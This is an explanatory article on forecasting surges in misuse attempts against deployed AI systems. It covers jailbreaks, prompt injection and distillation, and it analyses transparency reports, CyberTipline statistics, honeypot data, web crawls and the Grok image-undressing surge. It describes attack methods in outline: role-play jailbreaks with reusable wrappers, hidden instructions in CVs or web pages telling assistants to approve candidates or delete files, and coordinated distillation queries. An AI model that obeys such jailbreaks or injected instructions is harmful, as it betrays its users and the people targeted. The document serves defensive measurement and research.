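# Forecasting surges in misuse attempts against deployed AI systems from external events

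## What adversarial pressure on deployed AI is, and what a forecast of it must state

Adversarial pressure is the number of misuse attempts that a deployed AI system receives in a given period, whether or not they succeed. A misuse attempt is a request or other input meant to make the system do what its provider forbids. Bored teenagers, criminals, state-backed groups and rival companies all make such attempts. A forecaster tries to predict when the number of attempts will rise sharply, using external events. These are events outside the counts themselves that may change how many people try, such as a product launch, a news story or a forum post describing a new trick.

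The question comes from computer security. Since the 2000s researchers have tried to forecast cyberattacks, increasingly from signals outside the networks under attack, such as announcements of new software flaws and chatter on hacker forums. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded one such programme in the 2010s. This work on software and networks applies only in part to AI, but it still supplies much of the evidence because AI providers publish few daily counts of misuse attempts. It also shows that attackers can know a method for more than a decade before they use it heavily. They have known since the 1990s about SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, but these attacks peaked only around 2010, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's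 National Cyber Security Centre. By then a great many websites used databases, and few of them had defences.

### Four kinds of attempt

The simplest misuse attempt is a plain request. For example, developers might train a homework assistant to explain a topic but never to write a whole essay. A pupil who asks it to write one on the French Revolution has made a misuse attempt, even if the assistant declines and the pupil gives up.

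A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. The same pupil might tell the assistant to play a famous historian, and then have the historian recite the essay. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists role-play among the manual methods, along with ciphers, uncommon languages and instructions never to refuse. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides such a prompt into the wording that gets round the refusal and the payload, which is the forbidden request. This division matters to a forecaster because the wording can be reused. One person can write it and post it with a blank at the end for thousands of others to fill in, whereas a plain request contains nothing worth passing on.

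In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, in order to change what the system does. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a language model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains invisible text telling the model to approve it for interview. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" for a wider family of attacks that includes text typed by the user. Here the term has only the narrower meaning. The attacker may never interact with the system directly, and one doctored web page can produce an attempt every time an AI system opens it. The number of attempts therefore depends on how much AI systems read as well as on how many people are attacking them.

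The last kind, usually called distillation, is copying a strong model by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. (NIST's "model extraction" is narrower and covers only the recovery of a model's architecture or parameters.) Developers legitimately distill their own models, and the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) acknowledge legitimate research uses even in their joint advisory against distillation by Chinese companies. Distillation becomes misuse when the provider has forbidden it. Each query can look harmless on its own. The sample prompt in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, which any office worker might type. It becomes an attack when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

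Distillation also shows that the number of misuse attempts depends on the unit of counting. Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies. These could reasonably be counted as three attempts, 24,000 or 16 million, but a forecaster who switches between units can make a surge appear or disappear.

### Attempts, successes and harm

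Two products connect attempts to what people ultimately care about:

successes = attempts × success rate

harm = successes × average harm per success

Because each factor can change independently, the three totals can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a provider receives 14,000 attempts in a week and 2% succeed, which makes 280 successes. It then blocks a popular jailbreak. Users whose prompt has stopped working try variations on it, so attempts climb to 30,000, but the success rate drops to 0.5%, which makes 150 successes. Attempts have more than doubled while successes have almost halved. Harm has also gone up if the 280 successes mostly produced rude poems and one of the 150 gave a criminal real help in breaking into a hospital's network.

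The drop in success after a fix has happened in practice. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. About 71% of the jailbreak prompts tested on the ChatGPT version of 6 November 2023 had success rates below 0.1. But the fix was brittle, since changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 0.477 to 0.857. These are old models, and the experiment measured how well prompts work rather than how often people send them. The rush of retries in the invented example therefore remains an inference, though a plausible one given how little rewording was needed.

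People confuse attempts with successes even in careful reporting. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The summary of Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) described this as a sharp fall in extraction "attempts", although the figure it quoted was for tokens (the small pieces of text that models produce) actually extracted. Distillers who got a hundredth of the data might have sent fewer queries, the same number or more. A forecaster who recorded that story as a 90% fall in adversarial pressure would have added an unsupported figure to the data on attempts.

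Harm is even harder to measure. In *The PPOu Framework*, a scheme for judging how likely malicious use is, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) advise investigators of real-world misuse to ask what the actor used the system for, who the actor was and how often it happened. They treat the severity of the harm as a separate question. A count gives only the frequency. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) tries to get closer to harm by estimating "uplift", the boost in capability that an actor got from the AI, but this requires investigating each case. Nobody could do that for thousands of flagged conversations a week, which is the main reason forecasts cover attempts rather than harm.

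### A running example

A hypothetical provider runs a chatbot that handles 20 million conversations a day. Its automatic filter flags 2,000 of them as misuse attempts by the user, with or without a jailbreak. That is one conversation in 10,000, or 14,000 flagged attempts a week. The provider has to count prompt injection and distillation separately, because a single distillation operation could far exceed the ordinary flags. MiniMax, the largest of the three operations that Anthropic described, sent over 13 million exchanges, equal to about 18 years of this provider's flags at 14,000 a week.

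A surge is a week with more than twice the median weekly count of flagged attempts over the previous eight weeks. The definition uses the median because one extreme week has little effect on it. Suppose the eight weeks, in order of size, brought 13,100, 13,400, 13,700, 13,900, 14,100, 14,300, 14,800 and 31,000 flagged attempts. The median is 14,000, halfway between the fourth and fifth values, so the threshold is 28,000. The average is about 16,000, so a threshold of twice the average would be about 32,000 and would miss a new week of 30,000.

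The rule identifies rises, so a high level that persists stops counting as a surge. After four weeks at 30,000, the median of the last eight weeks is 22,000 and the threshold is 44,000, so a fifth week at 30,000 doesn't qualify. The rule also doesn't adjust for exposure, meaning the amount of use that could contain an attempt. If a launch doubles the number of conversations and users behave exactly as before, flagged attempts also double, to 28,000, and a few more would count as a surge. That is appropriate for planning the work of human reviewers, but measuring whether users have become more hostile requires dividing attempts by the number of conversations first.

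Finally, flags are only a proxy for attempts. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of a dataset from 2023 and left it unchanged. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed grew from 0.2% to 5.5%. A drift of that size would lower the flagged count by about 5%, which matters little when the threshold is double the recent median. A sudden change is a bigger problem. If a new technique evades the filter entirely, attempts can surge while flags stay level. When engineers update the filter, flags jump even though users have done nothing new.

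### Forecasting, nowcasting and detection

A forecaster estimates the count for a period that has not begun. Nowcasting, a term from economics and epidemiology, means estimating the present or the very recent past from incomplete counts. Suppose some of the invented provider's logs come from resellers and arrive days late. On Monday morning the provider has 11,200 flagged attempts for the week just ended, and in past weeks the Monday figure was 80% of the final one. The nowcast is 11,200 / 0.8 = 14,000, which is an ordinary weekly count.

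Detection, which is what providers mostly describe in public, begins only after the rise in misuse attempts has begun. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the team picks up concerning activity from its own tools, partners and open sources, investigates it, identifies who is responsible where possible, and bans the accounts. The delays can be long. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign that the company had "recently" identified and whose earliest observed activity was in the first week of July. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign unusually early, while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

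Detecting an attack early is a borderline case of forecasting adversarial pressure. David C points out that an attacker who uses prompt injection will probably have to refine the attack, so failed calls to outside tools could reveal its early stages. A defender who watches for those failures may gain time before the first success. But the failures are themselves attempts, so they are already part of the pressure. Noticing them helps predict the success of one attack, but not how many other people will try.

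### Scheduled and unscheduled events

The dates of some external events are known in advance. A provider knows when it will launch a product, and election dates are public; Goldstein and Sastry mention that a provider might monitor use differently in the weeks around an election. For these events, the forecaster only has to estimate how much attempts will rise. The response can be very fast. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Attempts on the new model surged from zero, but the total across all Anthropic's models may not have changed, so a forecast that didn't name the system could have been judged either right or wrong. Launches can also bring new kinds of attempt, as the wave of sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok around the start of 2026 showed.

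A leaked technique has no date. Piet and colleagues describe jailbreaks as going through a process of diffusion, in which someone first discovers a method that works and large numbers of users adopt it later. A forecaster who looks a week ahead therefore has to estimate whether a leak will happen as well as what it would do:

P(surge) = P(leak) × P(surge if leak) + P(no leak) × P(surge if no leak)

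Suppose, with invented figures, that a serious leak has a 2% chance of happening in any given week, a leak leads to a surge half the time, and surges occur in 3% of weeks without a leak. Then P(surge) = 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 4%. Once a leak has occurred, the probability rises to 50%, but the surge may then be only days or hours away. A forecaster usually can't give a warning that is both early and confident for an unscheduled event like this, but might be able to for a launch whose date is known in advance.

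### From a warning to a forecast

"Expect more jailbreaks after launch" is the sort of sentence that circulates before a release. It is almost impossible to refute. More than when? After launch for how long? If attempts go up by 3% in the second month, its author can claim to have been right. A usable forecast leaves no room for that, and it has to state:

- the kind of attempt, in terms of something that the provider actually counts;
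- the system, including whether older models belong to it;
- the threshold that makes a rise a surge;
- the time window, with a first and a last day;
- the probability;
- the lead time, which is the interval between the warning and the surge it warns of.

The invented provider has a new model due on Tuesday 9 March 2027. On Monday 1 March, it might restate the warning as this forecast: "There is a 25% probability that in the week from Monday 8 March to Sunday 14 March, our filter will flag more than twice the median weekly number of misuse attempts from the previous eight weeks. The count includes all conversations with the chatbot, on both old and new models." The lead time, measured to the start of the forecast week, is seven days.

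The forecast no longer mentions "jailbreaks", because this provider's filter does not separate them from plain forbidden requests and nobody could check a claim about jailbreaks alone. It also gives the threshold as a rule instead of a number, because one of the eight weeks, 1 to 7 March, has only just begun on the day of issue. The rule will yield roughly 28,000 unless several weeks are unusual at once. The provider should leave the filter unchanged until 14 March, or at least run the old version alongside the new one, since an update could otherwise determine whether the forecast comes true.

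How informative a 25% forecast is depends on the base rate, the frequency of surges a forecaster would expect without knowing anything about current events. At the weekly base rate of 4% worked out above, surges come about twice a year. A forecast of 25% is then about six times the usual risk, even though a week without a surge is still more likely.

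## Counting misuse attempts from public data

The 4% base rate in the running example came from invented figures. To calculate a real one, an outsider would need at least a year of weekly counts from a single provider, and none of the large providers publishes them. Instead, they publish half-yearly totals, case studies and the number of reports they send to child-protection bodies. Outsiders also collect counts from decoy servers and copies of the web. Hardly any of these figures are counts of misuse attempts.

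### From attempts to a published number

A published figure is the product of four factors:

observed count = exposure × attempt rate × share detected × share reported

For a chatbot, exposure is the number of conversations, and the attempt rate is the number of attempts per conversation. Their product is the adversarial pressure. The share detected is the fraction of attempts that the provider notices, and the share reported is the fraction of detected attempts that the published figure includes. A provider can change either share overnight by updating a filter or a policy.

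Suppose that one in 8,000 of the invented provider's 140 million weekly conversations contains a misuse attempt. The filter catches 80% of these attempts, which gives the 14,000 flags mentioned earlier. The provider passes one flag in 100 to the authorities and publishes the total. A year later, the chatbot has 25% more traffic, and the provider has a better filter and a more cautious legal department.

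| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per week | 140 million | 175 million | × 1.25 |
| Attempt rate | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 8,000 | none |
| Share detected | 80% | 96% | × 1.2 |
| Share reported | 1 in 100 | 1 in 75 | × 1.33 |
| Reports per week | 140 | 280 | × 2 |

Reports have doubled from 140 to 280, although users are exactly as likely to misuse the chatbot as before. Misuse attempts have risen from 17,500 to 21,875 a week, but only because more people are using the product. Someone who sees only the report counts can't tell how much attempts rose or why.

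The formula also treats every flag as a real attempt. A filter that flags innocent material adds reports that don't correspond to any attempt. At Amazon in 2025, these false positives outnumbered genuine finds by about 250 to one.

### Transparency pages

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. It first reported 1.1 million bans, for July to December 2024, in *Platform Security* (2025), followed by 690,000 and 1.45 million in the next two half-years. For January to June 2026, it reported 11.4 million in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), almost eight times the previous figure.

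Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether misuse rose eightfold, because the company gives no figure for exposure and no breakdown of bans by reason. In August 2025 it mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy as grounds for a ban, but by January 2026 it also listed violations of its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on supported regions. The total could therefore include people who merely signed up from an unsupported country. Users appealed about 3.5% of bans in both of the last two half-years, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to nearly 11%. A new detector that makes more mistakes could explain that rise, though the rise doesn't prove there is one. The number of banned accounts also differs from the number of people banned, since the three distillation campaigns used 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

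The child-safety figures have similar problems. US companies that find suspected child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half, but for the first half of 2026 it gave the number of reports instead, which was 15,079. At first it relied on hash matching, which compares an uploaded image with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Later it added classifiers, which can recognise images that nobody has catalogued. Of the 2026 reports, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from the classifier for new material, so an outsider can follow the hash matches alone. The 2026 figures still can't be compared directly with those for 2025, because a report can contain several pieces of content.

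OpenAI's figures show how much the choice of unit can matter. The company sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. It sent 947 in the first half of 2024, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a summary of an Ars Technica article. Reports rose 79-fold between the 2024 and 2025 periods, while the pieces of content in them rose 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. The average report contained more than three pieces in 2024 and about one in 2025, so OpenAI had evidently changed how it divided material into reports. OpenAI also explains that it may file several reports about the same user or image, and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports. Google also publishes its NCMEC numbers, but not the share that involves AI.

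The EU's Digital Services Act has produced more detailed data. It requires tables in a standard machine-readable format, broken down by type of violation, method of detection and kind of restriction. These are close to what a forecaster needs, but they come out only once a year, cover only users in the EU, and count the provider's actions rather than users' attempts. OpenAI counts removing an item and closing the account behind it as two actions, and it records a warning as a suspension. It also cautions in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that changes in products, policies or methods may cause the figures to vary over time. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers eight months of 2025 and only the Claude.ai features that fall under the act.

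### Threat reports

Threat reports are narratives about particular operations. OpenAI started publishing them in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). That is about two a month. Google and Microsoft publish threat reports that also focus on actors and techniques.

A time series of these cases would mostly reflect when the companies choose to publish. In 2026 OpenAI published collections of cases in February and June, then reports on a Russian influence campaign on 25 August, a distillation campaign on 30 September and two more influence operations on 8 October. The distillation campaign dated from early July, so three publications in seven weeks do not necessarily mean that misuse attempts accelerated. Anthropic's report of 10 September covers cases it disrupted between December 2025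 and August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, so a December case could have been published nine months after it was disrupted.

Adding up the companies' cases can also give a misleading count. OpenAI notes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. Two providers might each report half of the same campaign, or one might report it while the other misses it. The case studies do give details about who was behind an operation, what they wanted and sometimes when they started. A provider could use these details to explain a rise it has already found in its own logs.

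### The jump in AI-related CyberTipline reports

Since January 2023, NCMEC has counted the reports to its CyberTipline that have a connection to generative AI. There were 4,700 in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. The 2025 figures looked like a surge in AI misuse. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) gives 440,419 reports for the first half of 2025, up from 6,835 in the same months of 2024, and *The Work Never Stops* (2026), also from NCMEC, gives 1.5 million for the whole year.

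Before training its models, Amazon scanned billions of publicly available items for known abuse images, removed the possible matches and reported them. Amazon puts the number of these reports at 1,098,047, or 73% of NCMEC's total. None of these reports involved a user asking an AI system for anything forbidden, so none represents a misuse attempt. After staff reviewed the matches, Amazon confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671 (99.60%) as false positives. Amazon (2026) gave the same figures in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, adding that it had changed its detection system to reduce false positives.

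Companies tick "Generative AI" on the CyberTipline form when a user has created an abusive image with AI, but some also tick it for a typed request, for a known image that a user uploads with a prompt, or for a known image in training data. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how this checkbox led to months of misunderstanding. In July 2025 the New York Times cited 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Other news stories and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. In January 2026 Bloomberg established that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material.

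Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, blames both organisations because NCMEC designed an ambiguous form and knew that companies used the box in different ways, while Amazon could have cleared up the matter with a few sentences. NCMEC replied that it was already modernising its system but that companies decide what to put in their reports. It added that Amazon's reports had contained neither the files nor their hash values.

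NCMEC has since revised the 2025 total to "more than 400,000" in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The parts are:

- more than 200,000 reports with too little information to show what role AI played;
- more than 145,000 about users who used AI to engage with or alter an abusive file, without a text prompt;
- more than 30,000 about users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt to try to generate abusive material;
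- more than 12,000 about material that companies found in training data;
- more than 7,000 about users who generated or possessed AI-made material;
- more than 3,000 about other uses, such as exploitation through chat.

Training data therefore accounts for only about 3% of the revised total, but the role of AI is unknown in about half of it. The figures are still hard to reconcile. An earlier version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page listed 133,000 unclear reports, and the revised total for the full year is lower than the 440,419 that NCMEC had announced for six months of it. The 12,000 figure is also odd, because an NCMEC official said in January 2026 that companies other than Amazon made just "a handful of reports" about training data, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026).

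Excluding training-data reports, the 2025 total is about 388,000, nearly six times the 67,000 for 2024. We can't tell from NCMEC's totals whether the 2024 figure includes the 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI unit filed that year. If it includes all of them, removing them would make the growth almost elevenfold. Any of the four factors could have caused the increase. The 79-fold growth in OpenAI's reports, for example, may be due as much to new products and better detection as to its users' behaviour.

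A change in the law can have an equally large effect. After the US REPORT Act required online platforms to report child sex trafficking, their reports of it rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC attributes the rise directly to the act. These reports concern online platforms in general rather than AI, but they show how much a change in the share of cases reported can raise the count on its own. Companies also often fail to label the AI-generated material they report. Between 2023 and 2025 they marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's own staff identified more than 158,000.

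Childlight, a child safety research institute, also warns that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge (EconoTimes, *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025*, 2026). The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain avoids some of these problems by counting AI-generated abuse images it identified itself. It found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). But this count covers only successful attempts, often made with models running on people's own computers, where no provider could have counted the failures.

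### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy system set up to record attacks. Its operator doesn't need a provider's cooperation and can log every connection to the second, and ordinary customers have no reason to connect to it. The security company GreyNoise set up honeypots that imitated servers running Ollama, a program people use to run language models on their own machines. The honeypots recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026.

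Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of those sessions, or 88%, in eleven days from 28 December (49,955 from one and 30,514 from the other). The sessions went through a list of more than 73 models to find badly configured servers that would give free access to commercial AI services. The messages were deliberately harmless. The most common was "hi", and another asked how many states there are in the United States. GreyNoise concludes that a professional was building a list of targets.

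The honeypots also recorded a campaign that tried to exploit a conventional software flaw to make servers contact machines the attacker controlled. Both campaigns targeted AI servers, but neither tried to get a model to comply with requests it would refuse. Honeypots of this kind measure interest in stealing access to AI or breaking into the computers that run it, and they would miss a wave of jailbreaks on ChatGPT.

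The concentration in two addresses matters for any claim that many actors reacted to an event. The honeypots recorded roughly 100 sessions a day outside the mapping campaign and more than 7,000 during it. The campaign's sessions weren't independent, because they came from a script that one operator started. If a widely read article about unprotected AI servers had appeared on 27 December, the rise would have looked like a large response to it, and a statistical test that treated the sessions as independent would have ruled out chance. But the operator might have been reacting to the article, or might have started the script because it was ready.

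The effective number of sources, a standard measure of concentration, is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each source's share of the total. The two addresses had shares of 54.7% and 33.4%, so the effective number is at most 1 / (0.547² + 0.334²), or about 2.4. If both belonged to the same operator, as GreyNoise's assessment implies, it is about 1.3, and the 91,403 sessions amount to little more than one observation of whether attackers in general responded to something.

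Counting addresses instead of sessions doesn't solve the problem. The other campaign used 62 addresses in 27 countries and peaked over Christmas, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours, which could easily be mistaken for a worldwide holiday effect. Yet 99% of its attacks had the same technical fingerprint, which indicates a shared tool. GreyNoise thinks the people behind it were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, whom companies pay for finding flaws. A more careful analyst would group the sessions by tool and infrastructure, remove the largest group and check whether the rise remained.

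The same check applies to the invented provider, because one person with a script could send 14,000 forbidden requests in an afternoon and double the weekly count. That would be a surge under the definition and would matter to the staff who review flags, but it would not show how users respond to news.

### Web crawls

Outsiders can look for traces of prompt injection because the attacker has to put the instructions somewhere an AI system will read them. In April 2026 Google published a search for such instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Researchers first searched for typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Google's Gemini model then classified the suspicious text as related to the page's subject or out of place, and people reviewed the results. The filtering was necessary because most of the initial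 hits were harmless, many of them in articles about prompt injection.

Much of what remained wasn't dangerous. Some site owners had hidden pranks in their pages, some wanted AI systems to recommend their business, and others wanted to keep AI systems away. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and several tried to make an assistant delete the files on its user's computer. Google judged most of these crude and saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. But malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

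An analyst cannot identify a surge from counts at only two points in time, even if both counts are perfect. A 32% rise over three months could come from steady growth of just under 10% a month, a single jump in December, or a tripling in January that had mostly disappeared by February. These histories would call for quite different forecasts. To recognise a surge, an analyst needs enough earlier counts to know what is normal and enough later ones to see whether the level came back down. A 32% rise is also far below the doubling that the running example requires.

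Google also left out the absolute numbers. A 32% increase could mean a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If pages appear independently of one another, the chance error in the difference between two counts is about the square root of their sum. For 25 and 33 that is 7.6, almost as large as the difference of 8, so chance could easily explain the increase. For 2,500 and 3,300 it is 76, much smaller than the difference of 800. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots. A snapshot with three billion pages would contain 50% more injections than one with two billion even if they were equally common in both.

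A crawl also counts pages that exist on a given date, so an injection from November that nobody removes appears again in February. The archive doesn't record how often AI systems open a page, so it can't show how many attempts occurred. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, where a new trick might spread fastest. Google's result is decent evidence that people were experimenting with prompt injection more than before, but a forecaster can't use it to connect the increase with any particular event.

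### Collections of conversations

Researchers have also collected real chatbot conversations. WildChat, for example, contains about a million time-stamped conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT models. An outsider can therefore count both the misuse attempts and all conversations on a given day, which no transparency page allows. They can also run the same detector over the whole period. This removes two of the four unknowns, since the share detected stays roughly constant and the share reported is 100%.

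The weakness is that people who use a free chatbot on a research site and agree to have their conversations published may differ a great deal from a provider's ordinary customers, and a link on one forum could change the mix of users within a day. The models are also several generations old. Collections of jailbreak prompts, such as the one by Shen and colleagues, record which methods people shared, not how often anyone used them.

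### What a provider would need to publish

Three things would be enough to make forecasts testable: daily counts of flagged attempts by category, the exposure on the same days, and the dates on which the detector changed. Two days from the invented provider might look like this:

| Date | Category | Flagged | Exposure | Detector change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2027 | Attempts by users | 1,980 | 19.8 million conversations | none |
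| 5 January 2027 | Prompt injection | 310 | 6.2 million pages and files read | none |
| 6 January 2027 | Attempts by users | 2,600 | 20.0 million conversations | new filter version |
| 6 January 2027 | Prompt injection | 465 | 9.3 million pages and files read | none |

Both categories rose sharply overnight. Prompt injection rose because the AI systems read more, as the exposure column shows; the rate was one in 20,000 on both days. Flagged attempts by users went from 1 to 1.3 per 10,000 conversations on the day the filter changed, so the new filter is the most likely cause. Publishing counts from both versions of the filter for a few weeks would show whether it was. Without the last two columns, an outsider would have seen only rises of 30% and 50%, and would have looked for a news event to explain them.

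The counts have to be daily because a reaction to an event may last only a few days, and a monthly total would dilute it. The most useful addition would be the number of distinct accounts behind each count, which would immediately reveal a case like GreyNoise's two addresses.

Providers may hesitate to publish counts because attackers could use them to learn whether a new trick gets past the filter, and competitors would like to know the provider's traffic. Publishing a month late would make the figures much less useful to attackers and would not affect the testing of forecasts, which happens afterwards anyway. Providers can keep their traffic secret by publishing exposure as an index, with the first day set to 100, since forecasters only need to know how exposure changes. The counts of misuse attempts should remain actual numbers, because a rise from 4 to 8 and one from 2,000 to 4,000 look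 identical in an index, but only the smaller one is likely to be chance.

With nine weeks of such rows, published by mid-April 2027, any reader could check whether misuse attempts surged in the week of 8 March and whether a filter update interfered with the count.

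## Surges after product launches

The invented provider expects a surge in misuse attempts in the week of 8 March because it is launching a new model on the 9th. The best public evidence on how launches affect misuse comes from Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok answers requests publicly on the social network X, so outsiders could count the images it generated as they appeared.

### Why a launch can raise attempts

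A launch can change both exposure and the attempt rate. The simplest effect is more users, which raises only exposure if the newcomers behave like existing users. For the invented provider, 40% more conversations would take weekly flags from 14,000 to 19,600. The threshold for a surge is about 28,000, so the attempt rate would then have to rise by only 43% to reach it (28,000 / 19,600 = 1.43), whereas it would have to double without the extra traffic.

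A new ability worth abusing raises the attempt rate, because people who had no reason to make a forbidden request now have one. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) describe an example on X in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. Someone who wanted a fake intimate picture of a real person used to need four steps: find a capable tool, upload a photograph of the victim, generate the picture in private and distribute it somewhere else. On X, a single reply under the victim's post was enough. People who would have given up at the first step could now make an attempt in seconds. The same ability also attracts people with harmless requests, such as removing a stranger from a holiday photo, so exposure rises too.

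Untested safeguards at first affect only the success rate of misuse attempts, which isn't part of adversarial pressure. But users copy requests that succeed, so weak safeguards later raise the attempt rate too. This effect is probably stronger on a public product than in a private chat. Whenever Grok complied with a request, everyone reading the thread could see the request and the result, and could reuse the wording under another post.

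The effect of publicity depends on what it shows. An advertisement with a family photo mostly adds exposure by bringing in ordinary users, while a celebrity's joke about undressing people raises the attempt rate because it gives the audience the idea of misusing the model that way. The status of being first to break a new model also raises the attempt rate. It motivates a few skilled people, each of whom may try hundreds of times, but this effect should fade quickly because only one of them can be first.

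### Grok's image editing, day by day

Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) notes that X's mobile app had let users do this since at least April 2025, long before the surge, through a menu that opened when they held a finger on an image. In late December, X added a button to its website that appeared when the mouse passed over a picture. Roboin wrote on 26 December that more people might now use the feature. This prediction was correct, but it included no number and concerned use rather than misuse.

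The main events were these:

- 17 December: Grok fulfilled the earliest undressing request of the new wave that The Quint, an Indian news site, could find on X.
- 25 December: Musk promoted the button with a video in which a user adds two children to a photo of a couple, as PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) describes.
- 27 December: The Quint found more requests, including a series that one user made under many different people's posts.
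- 29 December: Image generation took off, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026).
- 31 December: Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Copyleaks, an AI-detection company, saw roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, a figure that appears in Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal*.
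- 2 January: Requests reportedly peaked. Reuters counted 102 attempts to edit people into bikinis during ten minutes around midday in New York, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X*.
- 5 to 6 January: Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours, as reported in The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*.
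- 8 January: X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. (Some accounts give the 9th.)
- 14 January: X announced that it would stop Grok's account from showing real people in revealing clothing.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) uses data from a company that collects posts on X. It reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts of 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date. The daily average rose 14-fold, from about 35,000 to 489,000.

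The hourly rates are much less reliable as a series. Copyleaks estimated one image a minute on 31 December, or 60 an hour. Reuters counted 102 requests in ten minutes on 2 January, or 612 an hour. Oh's figure for 5 to 6 January is 6,700 an hour. The apparent tenfold growth every few days, continuing well past the reported peak, may mostly reflect how thoroughly each source looked. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, Reuters read requests for ten minutes, and Oh analysed a full day of images. Indicator also misreports Oh's 6,700 as a 24-hour total, which would make the rate 279 an hour and wrongly suggest that misuse had more than halved since 2 January.

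### How much of the rise was misuse

The 14-fold rise covers every picture that Grok posted, including harmless ones. Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of the pictures, or 1.8 million, were sexualised. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to detect women and the other to identify sexual images, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, estimated the share at 65%, or about three million images, using a random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January.

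The sampling error for a sample of 20,000 is less than one percentage point, so chance can't explain the gap between 41% and 65%. Conger and colleagues counted only women, while the Center counted people of any age or sex. The Center also included anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, so a holiday photo of someone in swimwear on a beach would count.

Neither estimate has a separate share for the days before 31 December, and without it nobody can calculate how much the misuse itself rose:

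rise in sexualised images = rise in all images × (share after / share before)

The table applies this formula to three invented values for the earlier share.

| Share before 31 December (invented) | Rise if the later share was 41% | Rise if the later share was 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 116 times | 183 times |
| 20% | 29 times | 46 times |
| 40% | 14 times | 23 times |

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. Six of those eight days came before Musk's posts, but the report doesn't divide the images by day, and the busy last two days may dominate the sample. For example, 30% of the images might date from before 31 December. The share of those earlier images showing people in minimal attire would then be 37% if the later share was 60%, or 13%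 if the later share was 70%. The table shows how much that difference matters.

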